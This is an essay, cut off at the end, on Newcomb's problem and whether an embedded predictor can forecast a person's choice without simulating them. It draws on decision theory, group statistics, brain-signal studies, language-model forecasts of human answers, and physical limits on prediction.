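# Can a predictor forecast an agent's choice without simulating the agent?

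## Newcomb's problem, determinism, and two ways to predict a choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people ought to choose when they are unsure of the outcome. An agent faces two boxes. The first is transparent and holds $1,000. The second is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast this choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and believes that the predictor is usually right, but cannot see the forecast.

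William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, came up with the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's *Scientific American* column for March 1974, printed Nozick's reply to readers who had written in about it. Nozick suggested picturing the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of our brains before making a forecast. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured one-boxing, 37 favoured two-boxing, and five proposed to cheat. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four held that no such predictor can exist, because supposing that one does leads to a contradiction. Those last 17 were concerned with whether and how anyone could make such forecasts, rather than with which boxes to take.

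### The two calculations

The payoffs depend on the forecast and the choice together.

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the act with the highest expected value conditional on one's having done it. To apply it one needs the predictor's accuracy, R, the probability that the forecast is right. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, takes R to be the same for agents who one-box and agents who two-box, and works out the expected values like this:

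- One-boxing: R × 1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

With R = 0.9, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005. For a large prize M and a small prize K, the condition is R > 1/2 + K/(2M). Even if the large prize were only ten times the small one, an accuracy above 0.55 would be enough.

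Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The choice cannot affect what is already in the opaque box. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the million being there. The expected value of one-boxing is then p × 1,000,000, and that of two-boxing is p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p and R are. The two theories therefore lead to different choices once R exceeds 0.5005.

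Nozick argues for the causal side by comparing Newcomb's problem to the case of a man who knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and T did not carry the gene for it. Anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency toward scholarship. The man slightly prefers being an academic to being a professional baseball player. Going to graduate school would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young. Nozick thought it would be "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for this reason, since the man's choice of career doesn't change who his father is. Two-boxers likewise think their choice doesn't change whether the million is in the box. They accept that they will probably leave with $1,000 but think taking both boxes is right anyway. Nozick admitted, though, that the comparison cannot settle the matter alone, and that anyone who offers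 it must explain why the answer seems so obvious in the man's case and so doubtful in Newcomb's problem.

EDT and CDT conflict once R exceeds 0.5005, so an "accurate" predictor can be anything from slightly better than chance to practically infallible. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and he presumed that everyone would take both boxes if R were only 0.6. Neal thinks he was wrong about what people would do, and notes that philosophers who need a number often choose 90%. Neal also thinks that existing statistical methods could produce an R high enough for EDT and CDT to conflict, but that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the agent's thoughts. If so, whether a predictor can do without simulation depends on how accurate it has to be.

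R also differs from the share of forecasts that come true. Suppose 95 of every 100 agents two-box. A predictor who always forecasts two-boxing will be right in 95% of cases without knowing anything about the individual agents, but wrong about every one-boxer. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a similar objection to the problem in 1975. Neal responds by requiring the same accuracy for both groups, which rules out this strategy.

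### Determinism and the two sets

Neal's predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look directly into the future. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has prepared the boxes, so the predictor must base its prediction on the state of the world before most of that thinking has happened. Determinism makes this seem possible, at least in principle.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer calls a world deterministic if, given how things are at one time, natural law fixes how they go from then on. The laws therefore define a function F. If S₀ is the complete state of the world when the forecast starts, then the world can be in only one state at each later time t, Sₜ = F(S₀, t).

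The description must be complete because something far away can affect a choice. Hoefer imagines Mary, who notices a bright blue star on a clear night and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier, the light she would see had not yet reached the solar system, so even a perfect description of the solar system at that date would have left her decision open. If nothing travels faster than light, the description has to cover a sphere one light-month in radius. A smaller region is enough only if nothing from outside reaches it before the choice.

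Deterministic laws in this ordinary sense fix events only given a starting state, so a predictor has to find out about that state as well as the laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Determinism* mention a stronger thesis, that the fundamental laws fix every event without a separate starting condition. The philosopher Eddy Chen discusses this thesis under the name "strong determinism". A predictor who knew such laws could in principle derive the whole history of the world from them, and would need observation only to pick out the right agent.

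The classic picture of a perfect predictor comes from Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), which grew out of a 1795 lecture. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the situation of everything in it, and that is also "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis". It would know both the past and the future. Such an intelligence has to know S₀, and it also has to be able to work out what F does to S₀, a requirement that is easy to overlook.

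Each initial state has only one future under the laws, so the states that lead an agent to the boxes and on to a choice fall into two sets with no overlap, one leading to one-boxing and the other to two-boxing. (This leaves out the rare state that leads to some other choice, such as taking only the $1,000 box.) Predicting the choice means finding out which set contains the actual initial state. Can a predictor do this accurately without running through the agent's deliberation step by step?

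Determinism guarantees that there is an answer, but not that anyone can find it or that finding it takes little computation. Newcomb devised a variant of the problem for a different purpose, and it illustrates this difference. The predictor puts a slip of paper with an integer on it in the second box, and the agent gets the million only if the integer is prime. Whether a given number is prime was never up to anyone. But the last digit of a 300-digit number is enough to show that it is even, while establishing that such a number is prime takes a great deal of arithmetic. Determining whether an agent belongs to the one-box set could be as easy as checking evenness, as hard as checking primality, or harder still.

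Nozick went further and denied that determinism entails predictability "even in principle". The laws might not be recursive, he wrote, which would mean that no mechanical procedure could compute their consequences. For finite predictors inside the world, Hoefer's verdict in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all". Prediction can succeed without determinism too. A world with some chance in it may have very regular parts, and a predictor who wants an R of 0.9 needs only agents with strong and detectable tendencies. (Whether an agent whose choice the laws already fix has any real choice to make is a separate complaint, and it would arise even if nobody could forecast anything.)

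The forecast is a single yes or no, so the predictor only needs to know which side of the border the initial state lies on. Suppose that observation narrows the possible states to a region E. If all of E lies in the one-box set, the forecast is certain. If E straddles the border, the predictor's best policy is to name the more probable side, and its chance of being right is the larger of P(one-box set | E) and P(two-box set | E). When 90% of the probability falls on one side, the forecast has a 90% chance of being right, however many details about the agent remain unknown.

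### Simulation and inspection

A predictor might find out which side the state is on by simulation or by inspection. In simulation, it reproduces the steps of the agent's deliberation in order, on a copy or a detailed model, and observes the resulting choice. Inspection means forecasting the choice from facts about the initial state without reproducing those steps.

One way to predict a chess program's moves is to run a copy on a second machine and feed it the same opposing moves. If the copy is exact and the program uses no outside source of chance, this works for every move, and on an equally fast machine it takes about as long as the original. Prediction can also rely on habit. A club player may know that a certain opponent always opens by pushing the king's pawn two squares, and can then forecast the first move with great confidence without calculating any chess, though this knowledge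 is of little help by move ten.

Laplace gives a similar example from astronomy. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. The gaps of 76 and 75 years between those appearances are enough to make roughly that prediction. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn had disturbed the comet's path. After "immense calculations" he put its closest approach to the sun toward the beginning of April 1759, a date that Laplace considered confirmed by observation. Clairaut's date was more precise, but Halley's prediction was enough for anyone who only wanted to know whether the comet would return before 1765.

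Simulation and inspection differ in degree. Clairaut traced the comet's path in simplified form, accounting for the pull of only two planets. A simplified model of the chess program might search four moves ahead instead of the original's twelve. If an agent deliberates in a thousand steps, a model might reproduce all of them, fifty, or none.

Neal's two kinds of predictor are near the ends of this range. One sorts people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predicts that the agent will do what most people in that category have done before, without modeling the agent's thoughts. The other simulates the agent's thoughts and surroundings in detail, perhaps including how a coin lands if the agent decides to flip one. A predictor that reproduces more of the deliberation generally has to know more about the starting state, because a simulation that starts from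 the wrong state may well reach the wrong choice. Simulation therefore still requires observing the agent, if anything more closely than categorizing does.

### What can stop a predictor

Laplace's intelligence has all the data, can analyse all of it, and does not reveal its conclusions. A real predictor may lack data, lack the power to analyse it, or reveal its prediction, and fixing one of these problems does not fix the others.

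The simplest obstacle to prediction is missing information. Neal describes an agent who adds up the digits of their own phone number and takes one box if the sum is even. A predictor who knows the rule but not the number can do no better than chance, however much computing power it has. A predictor who also knows the number needs only a few additions. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, raised a similar objection in his letter to Gardner. The predictor would need to know about every light signal due to reach the agent's eyes before the choice, and could learn this in time only by some means faster than light. The objection has force against a predictor who needs the complete state, but much less against one who needs to know only which choice the agent will make, since most of the light that reaches people's eyes would not change that choice.

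A predictor may also have all the relevant facts but too little time to use them. Suppose the agent is a program that runs an hour-long calculation and one-boxes if the result is even, and the predictor has one minute on a similar machine. Unless there is a shortcut through the calculation, the predictor can have all the code and the input and still not know whether the agent will one-box. In practice, predictors often lack both information and computing power. In chaotic systems, tiny differences in the starting state grow into large ones, and Hoefer warns that this may put even a forecast about one well-defined part of the world over a limited time beyond any reasonable finite predictor.

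The last problem is an agent who reacts to the forecast. If both boxes are transparent, an agent could take both when the second contains the million and only the second when it is empty. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it puts the million in the second box and the agent takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the second box empty and the agent takes only that one. Either forecast would be wrong, so more data or faster machines wouldn't help. Neal also mentions an agent who does the opposite, and whose choice any predictor would forecast correctly, even by guessing. In the standard problem, the second box is opaque, so the agent can't react to the forecast in either way unless they can work it out by other means.

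## Predicting a person from partial observation

Neal describes a procedure for setting up a Newcomb problem that he thinks a wealthy, unscrupulous person could carry out today. He is answering a common doubt among philosophers that something as ordinary as sorting people into categories could do this. Arif Ahmed, a specialist in evidential decision theory, called the problem a "science-fictional situation" that no real person will ever face, even though the predictor he was discussing is right only 90% of the time.

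### Forecasting from groups

The procedure relies on the fact that groups differ, on average, in almost everything. Philosophy graduate students probably differ from other people even in how much they like popcorn, so it would be a coincidence if they took one box exactly as often as everyone else. Some evidence suggests that groups do differ in this choice, though only when it is hypothetical. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions a poll of the forum's readers in which 77% were at least 80% confident in one-boxing.

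A group as broad as "philosophy graduate students" may contain many one-boxers and many two-boxers. Combining attributes gives narrower groups, such as Neal's example of people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Four yes-or-no attributes divide the population into 16 groups. An attribute can help predict the choice without affecting it. Height probably has little effect on the choice, but a shorter person is more likely to be a woman, and women and men might choose differently.

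All the members of a group share a few facts and differ in countless others. Their possible initial states therefore fall on both sides of the border between the one-box set and the two-box set, and the predictor has to work with proportions. Neal uses three numbers for each group:

- w, the group's share of the population
- q, the share of its members who would take one box
- p, the probability with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member of the group

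The predictor finds out w and q by observation and is free to choose p. With two groups, the accuracies are:

- For one-boxers: (w₁q₁p₁ + w₂q₂p₂) / (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂)
- For two-boxers: (w₁(1 − q₁)(1 − p₁) + w₂(1 − q₂)(1 − p₂)) / (w₁(1 − q₁) + w₂(1 − q₂))

In each case the numerator is the share of the population that the predictor gets right, and the denominator is the share who make that choice. Each additional group adds a term to both sums. The predictor needs values of p that make both fractions equal R.

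Suppose that 80% of people belong to a large group in which 5% would take one box, and the other 20% belong to a small group in which 55% would. Out of 1,000 people, 40 of the 800 in the large group and 110 of the 200 in the small group would take one box.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group (w = 0.8, q = 0.05) | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Small group (w = 0.2, q = 0.55) | 110 | 90 | 200 |
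| Everyone | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

If the predictor forecasts whatever most members of the person's group do, it is right about 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4%) but only 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3%). It can equalize these rates by sometimes forecasting one-boxing for the large group at random. If it forecasts one-boxing with probability p = 0.139 for the large group and p = 1 for the small group, it is right about roughly 116 of the 150 one-boxers and 654 of the 850 two-boxers. That is 77.0% of each, the highest equal accuracy that these two groups allow.

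Requiring equal accuracy here reduces the number of correct forecasts from 870 out of 1,000 under the majority policy to 770 under the policy with R = 0.770.

Most of the money can also go to two-boxers even when R is high. In another of Neal's examples, 10% of people belong to a group in which 40% take one box, and everybody outside that group takes two. The predictor can reach R = 0.941 by forecasting one-boxing for 94.1% of the group and for nobody else. Out of 1,000 people, about 94 would then find a million in the opaque box, and about 56 of those would be two-boxers. The forecast is still correct for 94.1% of two-boxers, because those 56 are a small share of the 960 people who take two boxes.

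### Estimating the rates

A predictor can find the groups' shares of the population by sampling people and counting. The one-boxing rates are harder to find, because people's answers to a hypothetical question may differ from what they would do with a million dollars at stake. Neal's predictor therefore deceives a sample of people into believing that they are facing a real predictor with a proven accuracy of R, perhaps by bribing others to pose as past participants, and then observes which boxes they take.

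These observations show what accuracy the predictor could have achieved. If it is lower than the R quoted to the sample, the predictor starts again with new people and a lower R. Once the claimed accuracy matches the achievable one, the predictor can offer the game and truthfully tell agents that its accuracy is R.

The search could fail if people who hear that R is 0.7 choose in a way that makes only 0.65 achievable, people who hear 0.65 make only 0.6 achievable, and so on down to 0.5. Neal thinks this is unlikely. People may two-box more often when they think the predictor is less accurate, but he sees little reason for them to become less predictable. He grants that only an experiment could settle the question.

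Narrow groups also require a lot of data. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million groups, and estimating every rate by counting would take hundreds of millions of people. A statistical model that allows the attributes to interact only in pairs needs 231 numbers instead of about two million. The model's assumptions will be at best roughly true, so Neal suggests using it only to sort people into bands, such as those with an estimated 0–10% chance of one-boxing and those with 10–20%. The predictor then measures the actual rate in each band on a fresh sample. These rates are valid even if the model is poor, though a poor model will give bands that are less useful for prediction.

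Instead of modelling the agent's deliberation, the predictor has other people deliberate, counts what they choose, and assumes that the agent resembles them.

### What the agent must not know

Neal sets out the conditions for a valid Newcomb problem in more detail than most writers. The agents are human, and they include some careful thinkers and some people on each side. The predictor's examination must not alter how the agents think, and they can still change their minds after the predictor has filled the boxes. Each agent plays once, cares only about the money, and has good evidence for the rules and for the value of R.

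The most demanding condition is that nothing the agent knows may change the accuracy that the agent expects. Let B stand for everything the agent knows, including private facts such as having hated a course in decision theory. The condition is then:

P(forecast right | one-boxing and B) = P(forecast right | two-boxing and B) = R

EDT requires agents to use their own probabilities, given all that they know, so a predictor's record with the general public is relevant only if the agent has no reason to expect a different result in their own case.

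A story that Viger and two co-authors published in 2019 shows how the condition can fail. An oracle called Cassandra, whose forecasts are right 99% of the time, interviews contestants on a game show. One contestant takes a single box and wins $1,000,000, while philosophy graduate students in the audience scoff at her. The next contestant is a classmate of theirs. Cassandra asked her only whether she studied philosophy. The student takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

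The story favours one-boxing and appears to make fun of the student. Neal thinks she reasoned correctly. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, and that Cassandra had no other information about her. Before choosing, the student can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty, as surely as if it were transparent.

The same thing happens in Neal's scheme to any agent who knows their own group and its p. The probability that the million is there is p, whichever boxes the agent takes. The forecast will be right with probability p if the agent one-boxes and 1 − p if the agent two-boxes, which are equal only when p is 0.5. For a member of the large group in the example above, p is 0.139, so one-boxing is worth $139,000 on average and two-boxing $140,000. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, so they no longer conflict.

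Now suppose the agent knows all the rates but not their own group. This could happen if the predictor defined the groups by brain volume or gene variants. Of the 150 one-boxers in the example, 110 belong to the small group, so an agent who takes one box should assign probability 0.733 to being in that group. The probability that the million is there is then 0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770. Only 90 of the 850 two-boxers belong to the small group, so for an agent who takes both boxes, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.230 that the million is there. Either way, the agent should expect the forecast to be right with probability 0.770, as the condition requires. The choice is evidence about the opaque box only because it is evidence about the agent's group.

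An agent might also know their group but have little idea how its members choose. Neal works out what such agents should believe if they start by treating all one-boxing rates as equally likely and then learn that R is 0.7. If the two groups are equal in size, agents should still expect an accuracy of 0.7. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, members of the larger group should expect about 0.717 and members of the smaller group 0.631. Agents with stronger prior opinions about the rates can expect an accuracy much further from R. In one of Neal's cases, a two-boxer from the smaller group should think the forecast has only a 28.7% chance of being right.

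Private knowledge is harder to deal with. If the philosophy student had once been a military intelligence officer, she might think that Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still have no skill at predicting former officers. An agent who thinks of an unusually clever argument for two-boxing while deliberating has a similar reason to doubt the predictor. Neal suggests that the predictor keep its groups secret or make them so narrow that some seemingly unusual traits are common within them. He has little doubt that the scheme would be accurate enough, but concedes that whether it can meet all his conditions is "ultimately an empirical question".

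If an agent sees through the scheme, it becomes useless for testing decision theories, but the forecast can still be correct. For example, the philosophy student took both boxes, as Cassandra had predicted.

### Experiments with invented predictors

Neal doubts that anyone will ever carry out his procedure, but psychologists have already done something like the deceptive part of it. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky were mainly interested in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Their 40 participants answered several dozen questions about such games, then read that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their choice in one last problem.

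The last problem was Newcomb's, with points instead of dollars. Participants read in the instructions that 92% of earlier participants who chose only the opaque box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who chose both. A program with that record would have correctly predicted 92% of one-boxers and 83% of two-boxers, but no such program existed. Neal reports that 65% of the actual participants took one box and 35% took both.

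Shafir and Tversky also checked whether a real program could have predicted these choices from the answers. They found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these rates are probably too high, because they chose the rule and measured its success on the same 40 people. With enough rules to choose from, one will fit a small sample by luck. For example, a rule no better than a coin toss has about a 1 in 120 chance of being right about at least 28 of 40 people, so someone who tried 100 independent rules of this kind would more likely than not find one that did so well. That rule would still be right only half the time with new people.

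The rule's true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Neal thinks the researchers could plausibly have found a rule with an R significantly above 0.5 if they had used his procedure. But only about a dollar was at stake, and the participants spent little time deliberating, so a rule that worked for them might not work for people who have an afternoon to think about a million dollars.

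Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four studies with 1,305 people that bear on whether broad social groups differ as much as the scheme needs. In the first two, one box held a guaranteed $1 and the other held $3 or nothing. When the researchers falsely said that an AI system had predicted the choice, between 41% and 45% of participants took only one box, compared with between 15% and 26% when they said that a random process had filled the second box.

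Age, sex and other sociodemographic facts had no detectable association with the choice, and neither did beliefs about free will. The only personal characteristics associated with it were a greater willingness to take risks and a better knowledge of AI. This is evidence that a predictor would not reach a high R from demographic data alone. It doesn't refute Neal's claim that R can exceed 0.5005, which requires only very small differences. If two equally large groups one-box at rates of 51% and 49%, forecasting the majority choice in each gives R = 0.51, and a study of a few hundred people would be unlikely to detect a two-point difference.

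The payoffs also make the experiment an imperfect test of how people would choose in Newcomb's problem. With prizes of $3 and $1, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy, R, exceeds 2/3. Participants who heard about the AI system estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average, and at that accuracy both EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes.

In their last study, Naito and Shirado had participants play five rounds and told them the forecast after each one. The forecast was always one-boxing for some participants and always two-boxing for the others. Over the five rounds, the share of correct forecasts rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the system used no information about anyone. Participants who kept seeing the two-boxing forecast gradually switched to two-boxing. A predictor's record can thus improve because people adapt to its forecasts, even if its method doesn't improve.

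### Signals from the brain and from behaviour

A predictor could also measure something in the agent shortly before the choice. Soon, Brass and colleagues reported doing this with a brain scanner in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008). Participants pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it, while letters appeared one after another on a screen. They then reported which letter had been showing when they made up their minds. The researchers trained a program on scans taken before some of the presses, and it forecast which button the participant would choose in others.

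The forecasts were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to a press release on the science news service idw, they came up to seven seconds before the participant was aware of deciding. The paper puts this at up to ten seconds, because the scanner measures changes in blood flow, which lag behind brain cell activity. Forecasting when participants would press was a separate task. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, activity in a brain area involved in movement predicted the timing up to five seconds before people consciously decided to press.

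An accuracy of 60% would be enough for EDT and CDT to conflict in Newcomb's problem, but people choose between two equivalent buttons without reasons and with hardly any deliberation. John-Dylan Haynes, who co-wrote the study, said in an interview quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The “free will” experiment* (2010) that decisions such as which house to buy or which job to take are hard to reproduce in a scanner. The researchers also did not know whether a person could still reverse a decision after the brain had begun to prepare it.

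Electrodes inside the brain give a clearer signal than a scanner, but their forecasts reach less far ahead. In 2011, Itzhak Fried and colleagues published recordings from patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The patients moved when they chose and reported when they had first felt the urge. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions*, a review that covers such experiments, explains that cells in the medial frontal cortex became steadily more active from several hundred milliseconds before the reported urge. When patients chose which hand to move, activity increased more in cells on the opposite side of the brain. From about 250 such cells, Fried's group could tell 700 milliseconds ahead that a decision to move was coming, with more than 80% accuracy, where guessing would have been right half the time. Because this is a forecast that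 a movement is about to happen, it is not directly comparable with a forecast of which of two buttons someone will press.

In 2013 the philosopher Peter Slezak proposed using signals of this sort to build a real Newcomb predictor. He relied on the finding that scalp electrodes can detect a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it, and the predictor would fill the box in that interval. Neal calls it "ridiculous" to allow less than half a second between prediction and choice. Any thinking done before the forecast could influence it and so affect what is in the opaque box, and an agent wired to Slezak's device has finished deliberating by the time the device makes its forecast.

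Ten seconds of warning would not help much either. The signals in these experiments come from a choice that is already forming, so a predictor that relies on them has to wait until the end of the agent's deliberation. A predictor can measure a stable feature of the brain, such as its volume, weeks in advance, but can use it only as one more attribute for sorting people into groups.

People can also pick up signals from each other in conversation. In 1993 the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had small groups of strangers talk for half an hour before playing the prisoner's dilemma once with each other. The players forecast one another's choices better than chance. Most of them cooperated, so always forecasting cooperation would also have been right most of the time, and the hard part was picking out the defectors. The players made their forecasts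 much further ahead than in the brain experiments, using only what they had seen and heard.

### Forecasts by language models

Large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, can also forecast choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) took an existing model with 70 billion adjustable parameters and trained it further on descriptions of psychology experiments and participants' choices in them. The data covered 160 experiments and more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The resulting model, also called Centaur, forecasts what a participant will choose next. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

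Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur outperformed the best specialised models for these tasks, but they object that it predicts behaviour without containing any account of the mental processes that produce it. For example, it does not specify how long any mental process takes. They also argue that it could learn equally well from data that no human mind would generate, such as results in which people remember long lists of words better than short ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly credits Centaur with effective predictions of some participants' decisions while raising theoretical concerns about it.

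These criticisms are aimed at the idea that Centaur could lead to a theory of how the mind works, which a Newcomb predictor doesn't need. If the critics are right, Centaur shows that a predictor can forecast many human choices without following the steps that lead to them. Orr and colleagues also find it unclear how well Centaur would handle something unexpected, since it has learned from such a wide range of experiments. Newcomb's problem with a real million dollars would be unlike any paid psychology experiment.

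Centaur learned from the choices of thousands of people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) instead describes an attempt to forecast particular individuals from what they had said about themselves. An automated interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and their views on society. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. They then compared its answers with the person's own answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, which the model had not seen. The results below are from a later revision of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5.

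| Basis of the forecast | Survey answers forecast correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The same, using a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts were barely more useful than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. This is consistent with Naito and Shirado, who found no link between such facts and one-boxing. The interviews helped considerably more. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

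*Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that an earlier figure of 85% for these interview-based models means 85% of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. The share of answers that the models got right was therefore lower. A predictor could in principle exceed the 79.5% in the table. Suppose that on every yes-or-no question a person has an 88.4% chance of giving one particular answer on any occasion. Two of their answers will then agree with probability 0.884² + 0.116² = 0.795. A predictor who knew which answer the person leaned toward would be right 88.4% of the time, because only the person's answer would vary.

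Park and colleagues call their models simulations, but they have not shown that the models go through the same steps as the participants. In some cases the model found the answer in what a person had said on another topic. In others it used general knowledge, as when it inferred that a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. The researchers estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. They also tried a much simpler statistical method, which combines many small decision trees, each a series of branching questions about a person's demographic facts and other survey answers. This method does not copy a person's thinking, but it reached 72.6%, about the same as the language model with interviews and surveys. It did have the advantage of learning from other participants' answers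 to the same question.

The models were much worse at predicting choices with money at stake. Park and colleagues had the same people play five economic games, including a prisoner's dilemma, and put all the choices on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave a mean error of 0.28. The language model's error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, so the extra information did not help. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from the original ones by only 0.21, so their inconsistency does not fully explain the model's error. Models with extra training on other participants' choices lowered the error to between 0.24 and 0.25, but did so by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone.

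The language model erred in these games partly because its choices were closer than the participants' own to those that would earn the most money. The researchers suggest that interviews may bring out the values people express without showing how they act on them when they have something to gain or lose. A choice between one box and two is more like these games than like a survey question about religion or politics. A predictor that gives everyone the same forecast also fails Neal's requirement of equal accuracy, however small its average error.

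## What a predictor inside the world can learn about its initial state

Surveys, interviews and brain scans give a predictor only a small part of the agent's initial state. How much of that state could the predictor learn if it had unlimited computing power and could immediately work out everything that follows from its data?

An external predictor is imagined to stand outside the world and not affect it, so we can stipulate that it knows everything. Laplace's intelligence is usually pictured this way. An embedded predictor is a physical part of the world it forecasts, so it has to learn about that world through measurements and signals. Neal's predictor is embedded, and so is any predictor that could actually fill the boxes.

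In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019) calls an embedded system a "natural oracle" if it can predict every future event from its knowledge of the past. She argues that determinism does not make natural oracles possible, because no embedded system can know the complete state of the world. She focuses on a device that does the opposite of any forecast revealed to it, but her two arguments about knowledge also apply when the forecast stays secret.

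### Knowing that nothing else exists

The first argument is about Newtonian physics. Let C be all the events in the history of the world up to some moment, and let e be an event a fraction of a second later. Ismael argues that C and the laws together do not guarantee e. Some possible histories obey the same laws and include every event in C, but also contain an extra object that changes the forces and prevents e. Newtonian physics has no speed limit, so this object could come from any distance and still arrive in time.

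Suppose a predictor has listed the location of every particle in the agent's brain, the room and the surrounding city, and calculates that the agent will one-box at noon. A second before noon, a meteorite that was not on the list comes through the ceiling, and the forecast is wrong even though everything on the list was accurate. Adding the meteorite to the list would not help, because there could always be another one. To guarantee its forecast, the predictor must also know that nothing else exists, and an embedded predictor could collect facts forever without learning that.

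This rules out a guarantee, but a predictor can be very accurate without one. Clairaut predicted the return of Halley's comet to within about a month, before anyone had discovered Uranus or Neptune. A predictor can also learn from experience how often unlisted objects spoil its forecasts. If they spoil the forecast for one agent in 10,000, R can still be as high as 0.9999.

### Signals that have not arrived

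Relativity helps the predictor in one way, because only a limited region can affect a given choice, as with Mary and the blue star. The past light cone of an event consists of all the places and times from which a signal could reach it without exceeding the speed of light. In special relativity, the state of everything in a complete cross-section of this cone, at any earlier time, is enough to determine the event, so the predictor doesn't need to know what exists outside the cone.

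Ismael's second argument is that an embedded predictor can never have all the data from such a cross-section before the event. Suppose it is noon, and the predictor is in the room with an agent who will choose at 1 p.m. Anything within one light-hour of the room at noon, or about 1.08 billion kilometres, could affect the choice. That includes the sun and Jupiter but not Saturn. At noon, however, the predictor has up-to-date information only about its immediate surroundings.

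| Place | Distance in light-minutes | Latest news available at noon | Latest events that could affect the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room | 0 | 12:00 | 1:00 |
| The sun | 8 | 11:52 | 12:52 |
| Jupiter (at a typical distance) | 40 | 11:20 | 12:20 |
| Edge of the sphere | 60 | 11:00 | 12:00 |

At every distance, a predictor forecasting at noon is missing exactly one hour of the events that could affect a choice at 1 p.m. Starting from an earlier state of the world does not help. To forecast the choice from the state at 11 a.m., the predictor would need to know about everything within two light-hours, but by noon it can have heard only from places within one. If it starts from the state a day before noon, it needs data from everywhere within 25 light-hours but can have received data only from within 24. Posting observers throughout the solar system would not help either, since their reports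 can't travel faster than light.

In relativity, observers who move differently can disagree about whether a distant event happens before or after noon in the room, and neither is wrong. Ismael therefore thinks there is no objective sense in which the missing events are already fixed at noon, and she calls knowledge of the complete state "information from the future". This view is more controversial than her point about signals, but a predictor lacks the data even if the events have already happened and signals from them are on their way.

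She also distinguishes determinism, which here means that the complete state of the world at a time fixes everything later, from the claim that every event has earlier causes that guarantee it some time in advance. People often confuse the two, but in special relativity determinism can be true even if the second claim is false.

How much this reduces accuracy depends on what arrives during the hour. Most signals from space are regular, like sunlight, or too weak to notice. The predictor can also put the agent in a closed room with thick walls. Gravity and some particles would still get through, and the predictor could not know about all of them in advance. They would spoil the forecast only if the agent's choice were extremely sensitive to small disturbances.

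### Errors that double

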